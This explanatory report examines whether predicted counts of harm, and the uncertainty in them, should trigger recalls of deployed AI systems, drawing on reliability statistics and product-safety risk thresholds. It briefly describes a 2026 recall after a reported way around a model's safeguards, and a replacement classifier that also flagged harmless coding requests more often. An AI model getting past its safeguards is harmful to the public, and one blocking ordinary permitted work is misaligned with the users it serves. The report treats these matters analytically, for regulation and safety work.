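# Predicted Harms and Prediction Uncertainty as Triggers for Recalling Deployed AI Systems

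## What a recall order is and what a predicted count of harms measures

A recall is an order or decision to return a product already in use to its maker, or to disable, repair or replace it. Manufacturers recall products on their own initiative, and regulators can order them to. The practice developed for physical goods such as cars and aircraft parts, whose faults may be discovered only after thousands of units have left the factory. Much of the harm is still to come at that point, so one way to decide whether to recall a product is to predict how many more failures will occur if it stays in use unchanged. Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predicting the Number of Future Events* that decisions on whether to mandate a recall often rest on such predictions.

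Governments now face the same decision about artificial intelligence. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off two of its Claude models three days after their release. Whether governments should decide such cases by a predicted number of harms depends on what recalling an AI system does and what the number measures.

### Recall, withdrawal, patch and restricted access

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines both "recall" and "withdrawal", as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is a person or body that uses it under its own authority for more than private purposes. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the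 supply chain from becoming available on the market. If a car model had faulty brakes, a withdrawal would stop dealers from selling it, and a recall would bring back the cars already sold. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so an order can count as a recall even if few systems come back. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change either definition.

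Article 3 has no term for a patch, which is a change that aims to remove a flaw from a system in use without ending the service. In the car industry, recalls and patches overlap because the usual recall remedy is a free repair, and some of those repairs are now software updates sent over the air. For AI systems, the two are worth distinguishing because users still have a working product after a patch but not after a shutdown.

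Restricting access is milder than a recall because the system keeps running for approved users. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google chose a similar limit that September, giving Gemini 4 Argon a limited release and keeping it from the public. Both restrictions began at launch. A developer can also withhold a model entirely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). That was not a recall, because the public had never had access to the model, and there was no record of public use from which to predict harms.

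### How recalling a model differs from recalling a car

In the United States a car recall begins when the manufacturer or the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails to meet a federal safety standard. The manufacturer files a report and then has 60 days to notify owners by first-class mail. If the remedy is not ready, owners get an interim letter and later a second one. Owners then have to bring the car in, and many do not. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a completion rate of 62.1% for the major manufacturers' recalls of 2018 to 2022. This rate counts repairs made in about the first year, up to the fifth quarterly report, and excludes exported, stolen and scrapped vehicles. In 2024 NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls, covering over 35 million vehicles and items of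 equipment.

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet without holding a copy. Whoever runs the servers can start refusing requests within minutes, which ends supply and use at the same time. For hosted models, the distinction between withdrawal and recall therefore matters little in practice.

The June 2026 case shows how quickly a recall can proceed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with stronger and weaker safeguards. Late that day, Amazon's cloud unit said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Anthropic described the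 event as "recalling a commercial model" that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The shutdown went further than the order required. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A central switch is fast, but it can cut off more users than intended when the operator cannot tell them apart.

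Anthropic also delivered the remedy centrally. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, and found that it blocked the reported method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier in place. Users did not have to arrange the fix and could not postpone it. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and a patch of this kind gives every user the side effects along with the fix.

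Neither the switch nor the patch works once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numerical parameters it runs on, because anyone with the files can run the model on their own machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats the release of weights as irreversible. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it.

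These differences matter for any argument from predicted harm, because a recall prevents only the harm that would have come from the use it ends. Shutting down a hosted model ends nearly all use of it, although some users will move to another model that may have the same flaw. A car recall leaves a sizeable minority of the vehicles unrepaired. If a model's weights have already been downloaded, most use of the model might continue despite a recall order.

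### The predicted count

The predicted count is the number of harmful events that one expects over a stated amount of future use if nobody intervenes. In its simplest form it is a product of two numbers:

predicted count = exposure × rate of harmful events per unit of exposure

Exposure is the amount of future use in which harm can occur, measured in units such as flight hours, miles driven or chat sessions. Suppose the operator of a chat service expects 200 million sessions a month and estimates from its records that one serious harm occurs in every 10 million sessions. Over the next three months, the exposure is 600 million sessions, so the predicted count is 600 million divided by 10 million, or 60 serious harms. If the rate differs between groups of users or kinds of task, the analyst calculates the count for each one and adds the results.

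A predicted count is meaningful only once someone has chosen the period and defined the event. Over six months, the same service has a predicted count of 120, though it is no more dangerous. Severity affects the count only through the choice of which events to include. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but a count alone captures severity less well than probability, because sixty minor injuries and sixty deaths give the same count.

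The rate is usually the harder of the two numbers to obtain. Tian and colleagues work through a case in which 10,000 units of an unnamed product entered service in the same month. Over the next 48 months 80 of them failed, and the managers wanted to know how many of the remaining 9,920 would fail in the following 12 months. Simple averaging gives 20 failures a year. But the failure times fit a curve on which the risk rises with age, and from that curve Tian and colleagues estimated that each surviving unit had a probability of 0.00323 of failing during the coming year. Multiplying by 9,920 gives about 32 expected failures. The rate at which software causes harm can also change over time, even though software does not wear out. For instance, users may discover new ways to misuse it, or the developer may change it.

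### Three sources of uncertainty

The figure of 32 is an expectation, and the actual number of failures will probably differ from it, for three separate reasons.

Process variability is the random variation that would remain even if the analyst knew the true rate exactly, so collecting more past records does not reduce it. A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 tosses, and 9,920 units that each have a 0.00323 chance of failing will rarely produce exactly 32 failures. If the units fail independently, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the expected value, is √(9,920 × 0.00323 × 0.99677), or about 5.7. A year with 25 or 40 failures would not be unusual.

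The rate itself is an estimate, and the uncertainty about it is called parameter uncertainty. The 0.00323 comes from 80 failures. Another batch of identical units might by chance have had 65 or 95 failures in the same four years, which would have given a different rate. Parameter uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, but it depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of units observed. A developer with records of a billion chat sessions but only three known harms still has only a rough estimate of the rate.

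Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the assumptions behind a prediction, such as the shape of the failure curve. The managers had four years of failure data and asked about the fifth year, so the answer depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. Tian and colleagues warn that such extrapolations can depend strongly on the choice of curve, and that the data give little or no basis for choosing one when most units have not yet failed. They recommend relying on knowledge of the physical cause of failure where it exists. With a chat model, the doubtful assumption is more likely to be that next month's sessions will resemble last month's. A single widely shared jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, could make that assumption false within days.

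The relative size of the three uncertainties changes with scale. With 32 expected failures, the standard deviation is 5.7, or 18% of the count. With 3,200, it would be less than 2%. For an AI system in mass use, chance should therefore be the smallest of the three, as long as the harms occur independently of one another. If thousands of people copy the same jailbreak, the harms are not independent, and the count can vary much more widely. Errors in the estimated rate do not shrink with scale. If the estimate is half the true rate, the predicted count is half of what it should be. The usual statistical intervals reflect only process variability and parameter uncertainty. They leave out uncertainty about the form of the model, which analysts normally explore by repeating the calculation with other assumptions.

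### What could trigger a recall

A trigger is the condition that, once met, requires or permits a recall, withdrawal or patch. A predicted count competes with at least four others:

- Harm that has already occurred, for example what the AI Act calls a "serious incident", such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of a rule, as when a car does not conform to a federal safety standard, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
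- A dangerous capability, meaning something that the system can do or help a user to do, such as breaking into computer networks, even with no known case of anyone using it that way.
- A rate of harm per use above some limit, however many or few people use the system.
- A predicted count above some limit, which takes in both the rate and the amount of use to come.

The choice of trigger can reverse the decision on identical facts. The chat service with one serious harm per 10 million sessions and 60 predicted over three months easily passes a limit of one harm per million sessions, but fails a limit of 50 predicted harms per quarter. A service with the same flaw and half the users would pass both. If any serious incident is enough for a recall, both services fail as soon as the first harm is discovered. The June 2026 order seems closest to the capability trigger. Anthropic says that the government's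 letter gave no specifics, and that the company understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anyone drafting a recall rule for AI systems therefore has to decide whether to use a predicted count or one of the other conditions as the trigger. If the count plays any part, the drafter also has to decide how a wide prediction interval should affect the decision. A prediction interval is a range built to contain the future count with a stated probability. For the 9,920 units, the method that Tian and colleagues recommend for general use gives a 90% interval of 20 to 47 failures. If the limit is 40, the expected count of 32 is below it, but the upper end of the interval is above it. With these same numbers, a regulator who acts whenever the upper end exceeds the limit will recall the product, while one who waits for the lower end to exceed it will leave the product in use.

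## How the number of future failures is predicted, and how uncertain the prediction is

The interval of 20 to 47 failures among the 9,920 surviving units is based on data from those units and the 80 that have already failed. Statisticians call this within-sample prediction because it predicts failures among the same units that supplied the data. New-sample prediction would cover other units, such as a batch that has not yet left the factory. A manufacturer or regulator considering a recall usually needs a within-sample prediction, since the products are already in use.

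### From failure times to a forecast

The analyst knows the age at failure of each of the 80 failed units. For the other 9,920, the analyst knows only that the lifetime is longer than 48 months. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored. Leaving them out would make the product look much less reliable than it is, because every remaining lifetime would be under 48 months, although more than 99% of the units lasted longer.

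The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the whole record of failures and survivals is most probable. Tian and colleagues used a Weibull distribution, a common choice for lifetimes:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here F(t) is the probability that a unit has failed by age t. The scale η is the age by which about 63% of units will have failed. The risk of failure rises with age if the shape β is above 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and falls if β is below 1. The estimates were β = 1.518 and η = 1,152 months, or 96 years. Because the data stop after four years, this value of η is useful only for helping to determine the early part of the curve, and is not a serious forecast of lifetimes.

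The units in the forecast have already reached 48 months, so the analyst needs the probability of failing in the next year given survival up to now:

p = [F(t_w) − F(t_c)] / [1 − F(t_c)]

The present age t_c is 48 months, and t_w, the age at the end of the forecast period, is 60 months. On the fitted curve, 0.80% of units fail by month 48 and 1.12% by month 60. Dividing the difference of 0.32 percentage points by the 99.2% still in service at month 48 gives p = 0.00323, the probability that one of these remaining units fails by month 60.

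If the survivors fail independently, each with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. With 9,920 survivors and p = 0.00323, there is about a 95% chance of at least 23 failures and about a 95% chance of at most 42. Each figure is a one-sided 95% bound. Together they form a 90% interval, because there is about a 5% chance of fewer than 23 failures and about a 5% chance of more than 42.

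### Why plug-in intervals stay too narrow

The bounds of 23 and 42 are called plug-in bounds because they treat the estimate 0.00323 as the true probability. Tian and colleagues proved that in within-sample prediction, a 95% plug-in bound generally holds less than 95% of the time, however large the sample. In many other prediction problems, the error from treating the estimate as the true value becomes negligible with enough data.

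Suppose the manufacturer had put a million units into service instead of 10,000, and 8,000 had failed. With 100 times the data, the typical error in the estimate of p would be ten times smaller. But the estimate would apply to 992,000 survivors, 100 times as many as before, so the resulting error in the count would be ten times larger. Chance variation in the count would also grow tenfold, from a standard deviation of 5.7 to 57. As a share of the expected count, parameter error and chance variation shrink at the same rate, so parameter error never becomes negligible compared with chance variation.

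The size of the shortfall depends on one ratio. Let v be the variance in the count that comes from error in p, divided by the variance that comes from chance. The theorem's limit for the true coverage of a 95% upper plug-in bound simplifies to

coverage = Φ(1.645 / √(1 + v))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If v is 0, the bound holds 95% of the time. If v is 1, it holds 88% of the time, and as v grows the coverage falls towards 50%, no better than a coin toss. For the 9,920 units, an interval that includes parameter uncertainty is 27 failures wide and the plug-in interval is 19 wide, which implies that v is about 1.

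For harms that occur at a constant rate, v is the future exposure divided by the past exposure. If a chat service uses one month of records to forecast the next three, v is 3, and the plug-in 95% upper bound would hold only about 79% of the time. With 30 months of records, v would be 0.1, and the bound would hold 94% of the time. The plug-in shortcut is therefore least reliable soon after launch, when there is little past use compared with the use being forecast.

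### Repairing the interval

The repair is to let p vary over the values that the data leave plausible. Only one real data set exists, so the analyst simulates others. The method behind the interval of 20 to 47, the direct bootstrap of Tian and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Simulate 10,000 artificial data sets from the fitted curve, each stopping at 48 months like the real one.
2. Fit a new Weibull curve to each and calculate p from it. The spread of the 10,000 values shows how far the original estimate could be off.
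3. Work out the binomial distribution of the future count for each value of p.
4. Average the 10,000 distributions and read the bounds from the result.

The average is a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count and accounts for parameter uncertainty. A variant, the GPQ ("generalized pivotal quantity") bootstrap, applies the simulated errors in reverse. If a refitted curve puts failures later than the curve that generated its data, the method moves the original estimate towards earlier failures. An older method, calibration, keeps the plug-in formula but uses a stricter level, perhaps 99%, chosen so that the resulting bound holds 95% of the time. All three methods have the right coverage in very large samples. In simulations with smaller samples, the two bootstraps that average over p were generally more accurate than calibration. *Constructing Prediction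 Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) proposes another method, which keeps every future value that a statistical test would accept as consistent with the past data.

The table gives the 95% lower and upper bounds for three real data sets in the 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues.

| Data set | Failures so far | Forecast period | Plug-in | Direct bootstrap | GPQ bootstrap |
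|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 80 of 10,000 units | 12 months | 23 to 42 | 20 to 47 | 20 to 47 |
| Aircraft-engine bearing cages | 6, with 1,697 still in service | 300 hours of service per engine | 2 to 9 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 20 |
| Heat-exchanger tubes in nuclear plants | 8 of 20,000 tubes | 7 years | 138 to 180 | 28 to 4,343 | 23 to 1,890 |

Correcting the plug-in interval changes little when there are 80 failures but a great deal when there are only eight, even in a sample of 20,000 tubes. The curve fitted to the tube data implies about 159 further cracks, and the plug-in interval makes that estimate look precise. Accounting for the many different curves that could have produced eight failures raises the upper bound to 4,343, more than a fifth of all the tubes. The upper bounds from the two bootstraps also differ by a factor of more than two, and calibration failed numerically and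 gave no bounds. Tian and colleagues interpret the high upper bounds mainly as a warning about how uncertain the forecast is. Whether a regulator should act on 28, 159 or 4,343 further cracks is a question for decision theory.

### The choice of failure curve

Even the repaired intervals assume that failures follow a Weibull curve. For the tubes, that curve predicts 159 further cracks in seven years, whereas a constant rate of cracking would give about 19. The data point to a rising rate. Inspectors found one crack in the first year, one in the second and six in the third, and if the rate were constant, six or more of the eight would fall in the third year only about 2% of the time. But eight cracks give little information about how steeply the rate is rising, and the forecast period is more than twice as long as the record.

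Several rising curves can fit the same failure record but diverge beyond it. In *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, Tian and colleagues compared the Weibull distribution with the lognormal and the Fréchet, after setting all three to agree over the observed range. Beyond that range, the Weibull always predicted the most failures and the Fréchet the fewest. If failures follow a Weibull distribution but the analyst fits a lognormal, the prediction interval will be too low, whichever method is used to calculate it.

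Engineers can seldom tell from the failure record which curve is right, but they can sometimes choose one on physical grounds. A lognormal curve suits damage that multiplies in many small steps, such as a growing crack or corrosion. A Weibull curve suits a system that fails as soon as one of its many similar parts fails, such as a chain. When the mechanism is unknown, analysts often use the Weibull because it errs on the side of predicting too many failures.

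Forecasters also use physical knowledge to decide which failures to include in the data. In *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009) forecast failures in an energy company's fleet using data on 710 transformers, of which 62 had failed. Seven had failed within five years of installation. Counting those seven as ordinary failures made the risk look roughly constant with age, but engineers knew that the paper insulation slowly decays. The researchers attributed the seven failures to manufacturing defects and assumed that no defective units remained, which the fleet's records could not confirm. When they replaced the Weibull distribution with a lognormal, the forecast for older transformers barely changed, while the forecast for newer ones, which required more extrapolation, fell noticeably. They warn that this kind of uncertainty about the model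 can exceed statistical uncertainty, especially in large samples.

A chat model has no insulation or metal to reason from, so an analyst would have to fall back on comparing several curves.

### Populations that mix different kinds of unit

Using a single p for all survivors also assumes that the units are alike, and the transformers were not. Engineers told Hong and colleagues that the older ones were overbuilt and could last far longer. The fitted shape parameter was about 2 for the old group and about 5 for the new, so one curve for the whole fleet would have described neither group. When p differs by group and by age within each group, the total number of failures follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which generalizes the binomial to units with different failure probabilities.

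Splitting the data into groups leaves some groups with almost no failures. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) treats each group's parameters as draws from a common distribution, so that groups with many failures inform the estimates for groups with few. In the paper's simulations, the intervals for a group with six expected failures became more accurate as failures accumulated in the other groups, even though the group's own data stayed as sparse as before.

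Prediction intervals were less accurate on real data. Lewis-Beck and colleagues also forecast monthly warranty returns for a product whose return rate varied with season, country and region. For the largest cluster of regions, one model's 95% intervals contained the true number in 15 of 24 cases and another's in 19 of 24. Accurate intervals would have contained it in about 23. One possible reason is that customers reported some failures late, and a developer's records of harm could well have the same problem.

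The users of an AI system can differ just as much. A chat model may be close to harmless for people who want help with spreadsheets and much riskier for people in a mental health crisis. If the second group grows faster than the first, an average over past sessions will understate future harm.

### When all units share one flaw

Grouping deals with differences between units, but a separate problem arises when something raises or lowers the risk of many units together. *A Model for Censored Reliability Data with Two Dependent Failure Modes* (Agrawal, Mitra and Ganguly, 2022) describes a small version of this problem, in which a common shock links two kinds of failure in the same device. A shock common to every device in use can dominate the forecast.

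Suppose that all n units have the same failure probability p, that p is unknown, and that the units fail independently once p is fixed. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits the variance of the count Y into the average variance when p is fixed and the variance of the expected count as p varies. For a fixed p these quantities are n·p(1−p) and n·p, so

Var(Y) = n·E[p(1−p)] + n²·Var(p)

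The chance term grows in proportion to n, and the shared term in proportion to n². As n increases, the uncertainty from chance therefore shrinks relative to the expected count, while the relative uncertainty from not knowing p stays the same.

The chat service described earlier is expected to cause 60 serious harms in 600 million sessions. If that rate were certain, the standard deviation of the count would be 7.7, or 13%. If the rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half its expected value, the standard deviation of the count is 31, or 52%. With 100 times as many sessions, the expected count is 6,000. Chance alone would contribute an uncertainty of 1.3%, but the total would still be 50%. If every user instead had a separately built product with its own unknown rate, high and low rates would largely cancel out, and the percentage uncertainty would shrink as the number of users grew.

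The formula also accounts for the failure of plug-in intervals. When past data grow in proportion to the fleet, Var(p) falls as 1/n, so the shared term grows only as fast as the chance term. If Var(p) stops falling, either because nobody is collecting data on harms or because p keeps changing, the shared term grows faster than the chance term and eventually exceeds it.

Hard drives show how much a changing p can matter. In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, Amer and Long (2026) studied 504,624 drives at Backblaze, a cloud-storage company that publishes daily records of its drives. They fitted statistical models to earlier years and predicted how many drives of each model would fail in the following year. They did this for nine test periods, the last a half-year. One forecast included parameter uncertainty but assumed that failure rates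 did not change from year to year. For the 169 combinations of drive model and year with the most past failures, its 95% intervals contained the true count only 44% of the time. When Amer and Long let failure rates vary from year to year, both for individual drive models and for the whole fleet, coverage rose to 92%.

The drawback of including yearly shifts was that the prediction intervals became wider. The typical interval's width rose from 0.58 to 2.24 times the expected count. For the whole fleet in 2023, the version without yearly shifts predicted 2,765 to 3,076 failures, and the version with them predicted 1,714 to 6,842. Only the second range included the actual count of 4,192.

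These tests made both versions look more accurate than they would be in real use, because Amer and Long supplied the operating time that drives actually logged in each test year, which a real forecaster would not know. They had also used the same years while developing the models. The drives did not follow the formula exactly. The year-to-year change in a drive model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 63% for groups with ten expected failures, 41% for groups with a hundred and 27% for groups with a thousand. Shared variation shrank as groups got larger, but far more slowly than chance variation, which would have fallen from 32% to 10% to 3%.

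Copies of one AI model should come closer to the pure case than hard drives do, because all users of a hosted model version use the same weights, while drives of the same type come from different batches and sit in different racks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. Separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more strongly correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. The experiment did not test whether this effect persists as the number of AI agents grows, and markets may be a special case.

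Sharing a flaw helps the forecaster because every session provides evidence about the same p. After 60 observed harms, the standard deviation of the estimated rate is about 13% of the rate, however uncertain the rate was at launch. Heavy use of a model would therefore soon give a precise estimate of a stable flaw's rate, provided that the harms were reported. The uncertainty that remains after heavy use comes from unreported harms and changes in the rate.

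### Assumptions that do not carry over to AI systems

The Weibull forecast depends on age, which works for tubes and bearings because they change physically with use, but a model's weights do not. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, observe that failure in many AI systems has no natural time scale, so an error rate per task often makes more sense than a lifetime. They also note that one AI system can fail many times. A cracked tube leaves the population, so the binomial count includes only surviving tubes, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice remains in use. Models for recurrent events, which let the failure rate vary over time, are better suited to repeated failures.

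The choice of unit for measuring exposure is also less obvious. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists tasks, service time and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as possible units. Trials may not be independent, whichever unit is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) models each task as a separate success or failure, and excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next because an early mistake by such an agent can affect all its later tasks.

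The assumption of a fixed population also fails. The 9,920 units were all in service on the day of the forecast, and no new ones could join. This can be unrealistic even for hardware. Lewis-Beck and colleagues followed one type of Backblaze drive whose numbers fell from over 4,000 to under 500 within 26 weeks, mostly because the company retired them. The researchers had to update the count of drives at risk every week. The number of chat sessions next month depends on prices, competitors and publicity, so the forecaster has to predict that number as well as the failure rate.

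The hardest assumption to replace is that nobody is trying to cause the failures. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) lists adversarial attacks as a cause of AI failure, along with distribution shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from its training data. Shift can be gradual enough for an analyst to track, but an attacker looks for inputs on which the system fails, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence about the rate under attack. Experimenters can attack a system in the laboratory and record how long each success takes, and Zheng and colleagues describe such data for image classifiers. But those times depend on the methods the experimenters tried, and an attacker in the field may know better ones.

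## Whether a total count of harms is the right quantity to act on

Even if a regulator knew exactly how many harms an AI system would cause next year, it would still have to decide whether that total is the right figure to compare with a limit. The same total can come from a tiny risk to millions of people or a large risk to a few thousand. The total also leaves out the harm users may face from whatever they switch to after a recall, which can be worse.

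### Why scale matters

A total count of harms measures how much the public suffers, and it rises with use. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the failures cause about one death a century. If it sells 10 million, they cause about 100 deaths a year, although each driver faces the same risk.

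Totals also make different kinds of harm comparable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, helps companies divide their safety effort sensibly between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The paper concedes that the estimates would achieve this even without a threshold.

Product regulators take account of scale in different ways. British authorities use the *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). An assessor first rates a single item as low, medium, high or serious, according to the severity of the possible harm and its probability over the product's lifetime. A table can then raise that rating, but never lower it, according to the number of items in use. With more than a million in use, "low" becomes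 "high". OPSS says the resulting rating reflects a prediction of the actual number of harms, but the table is too coarse for that. Two million items that each had a 1 in 10 million chance of bruising someone would be expected to cause 0.2 bruises in total, and the table would still rate them high.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) has nearly the same grid for a single product but no second table, so the number sold does not affect the rating. The earlier guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) also excluded sales from the probability. Authorities were to consider sales later, when choosing a measure, because even a less-than-serious risk may need quick action if many people use the product.

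### Two systems and a limit of 50

Suppose a rule recalls any AI system predicted to cause more than 50 serious harms in the coming year. The table shows how the rule would apply to two hypothetical systems, whose users could all switch to a substitute that causes 1.5 harms per million users a year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Harms per user per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
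| Predicted count for the year | 100 | 20 |
| Decision under the rule | Recall | No recall |
| Harms if all users move to the substitute | 150 | 0.03 |

The rule recalls A but not B, even though B's users face a thousand times the risk. Recalling A would cause 50 extra harms a year, while recalling B would prevent nearly all of B's 20 harms a year. The rule has two separate flaws. It doesn't account for how the harm is spread across users, or for what they would do after a recall.

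### Rates and individual risk

A limit on harms per use would catch B. It gives every user the same protection however popular the product is, and the regulator doesn't have to forecast the number of users. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from aviation, the US standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. It notes that some of these systems are now used for work, such as emergency response, that has no accident record from which to derive a rate.

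The objection to using a rate is that it doesn't limit the total number of harms. If A grew to a billion users, it would cause 1,000 harms a year at the same rate. The comparison also depends on whether the rate is per user or per session. If B's users opened it a thousand times as often as A's users opened A, both systems would have the same rate per session, but a B user would still be a thousand times as likely as an A user to be harmed during the year.

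If 90 of A's 100 harms fell on 100,000 users in a mental health crisis, the average rate would also hide their risk of 9 in 10,000 a year, which is almost as high as that of B's users. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), faced the same problem with gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, a level often regarded as negligible. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

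HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out limits on individual risk, meaning one person's chance of death in a year. HSE generally regards a risk as unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it exceeds 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, it usually asks for no further action. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if those responsible reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limit rests on equity, the idea that everyone is entitled to some minimum protection. Below that limit, HSE relies mainly on utility, comparing the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents.

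If the harms in the example were deaths, A's risk would be at the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable, and B's would be ten times the limit for the public. This reverses the conclusion drawn from the total count. B's defenders could reply that using it is voluntary. TU Delft's chapter describes a Dutch proposal under which the acceptable annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for motorcycling, which is voluntary and benefits the rider, but only 1 in a million for living near a factory. B's risk is comparable to motorcycling, so this defence depends on whether its users know the risk is that high.

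Individual limits, however, ignore how many people are exposed. A system with a single user who faced a 1 in 100 chance of death would fail any of these limits, even though its predicted count is only 0.01. HSE also says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because activities that dangerous usually cause public concern first. Some regulators therefore look at both total and individual risk, as aviation authorities do when they assess risk across a fleet and to each person. Health Canada separately rates the risk to a product's users and to a wider population, such as all young children in the country, but its population figure is still a probability per person, so it cannot replace a count. OPSS's two tables come closer to combining the two. If the harms were deaths and each user counted as one item in use for more than a year, both A and B would rate as serious, A because of its scale and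 B because of the risk to each user.

### Severity and very large events

Unlike a plain count, the Commission's grid accounts for severity by setting a lower probability threshold for more severe harms. A potentially fatal harm is a serious risk if its lifetime probability is above 1 in 10,000. The threshold is 1 in 1,000 for a severe injury that is not life-threatening and 1 in 100 for a moderate one. Each step up in severity therefore multiplies a harm's weight by about ten. If A's 100 harms were moderate injuries and B's 20 were deaths, B's harms would weigh as much as 2,000 moderate injuries.

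The weights are hard to justify. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed values for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person. In 2001, its cost-benefit analyses valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and it considered higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. A regulator could avoid adding deaths to sprains by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, but its choice of limits would still imply a view of how the two compare.

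Very large accidents raise a different problem, because they can be too rare to affect an annual count. Safety engineers describe them with a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often an accident kills N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C sets the height of the line, and α sets its slope. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which builds in an aversion to disasters.

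HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. An accident that killed exactly 50 people at that frequency would add only 0.01 deaths a year to a predicted count. The Dutch line for industrial sites has C = 0.001 and α = 2, so it allows 50 or more deaths only once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times as strict. This gap suggests that neither number would transfer easily to AI. HSE based its criterion on what Parliament and ministers had accepted for the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, and warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks.

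People also disagree about whether deaths in a single disaster should count for more than the same number of separate deaths. The Dutch government has been inconsistent on this. The Dutch thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that the country's industrial criteria give extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defences count every death equally.

For AI, estimating the probability is the larger obstacle. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, well below the limit of 50, but many people would still want the model withdrawn. No record of past use could establish that the chance was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to derive numerical limits for several kinds of misuse, but found too little evidence to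 derive one for biological weapons. A trigger based on capability doesn't need this estimate, but Koessler and colleagues note that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since would-be attackers may lack access to the model or face good defences.

### Harm net of substitutes and benefits

A regulator who wants to reduce harm should care about the difference that a recall makes. If a system has n users and a harm rate r, and a share s of them move to a substitute with rate r′, then

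harms prevented = n × (r − s × r′)

For System A, r is 1 per million and r′ is 1.5 per million, so a recall reduces harm only if fewer than two-thirds of the users switch. If half of them switch, the recall reduces the number of harms from 100 to 75. HSE requires its staff to consider such effects, and gives the example that banning one solvent may increase the use of a more hazardous one.

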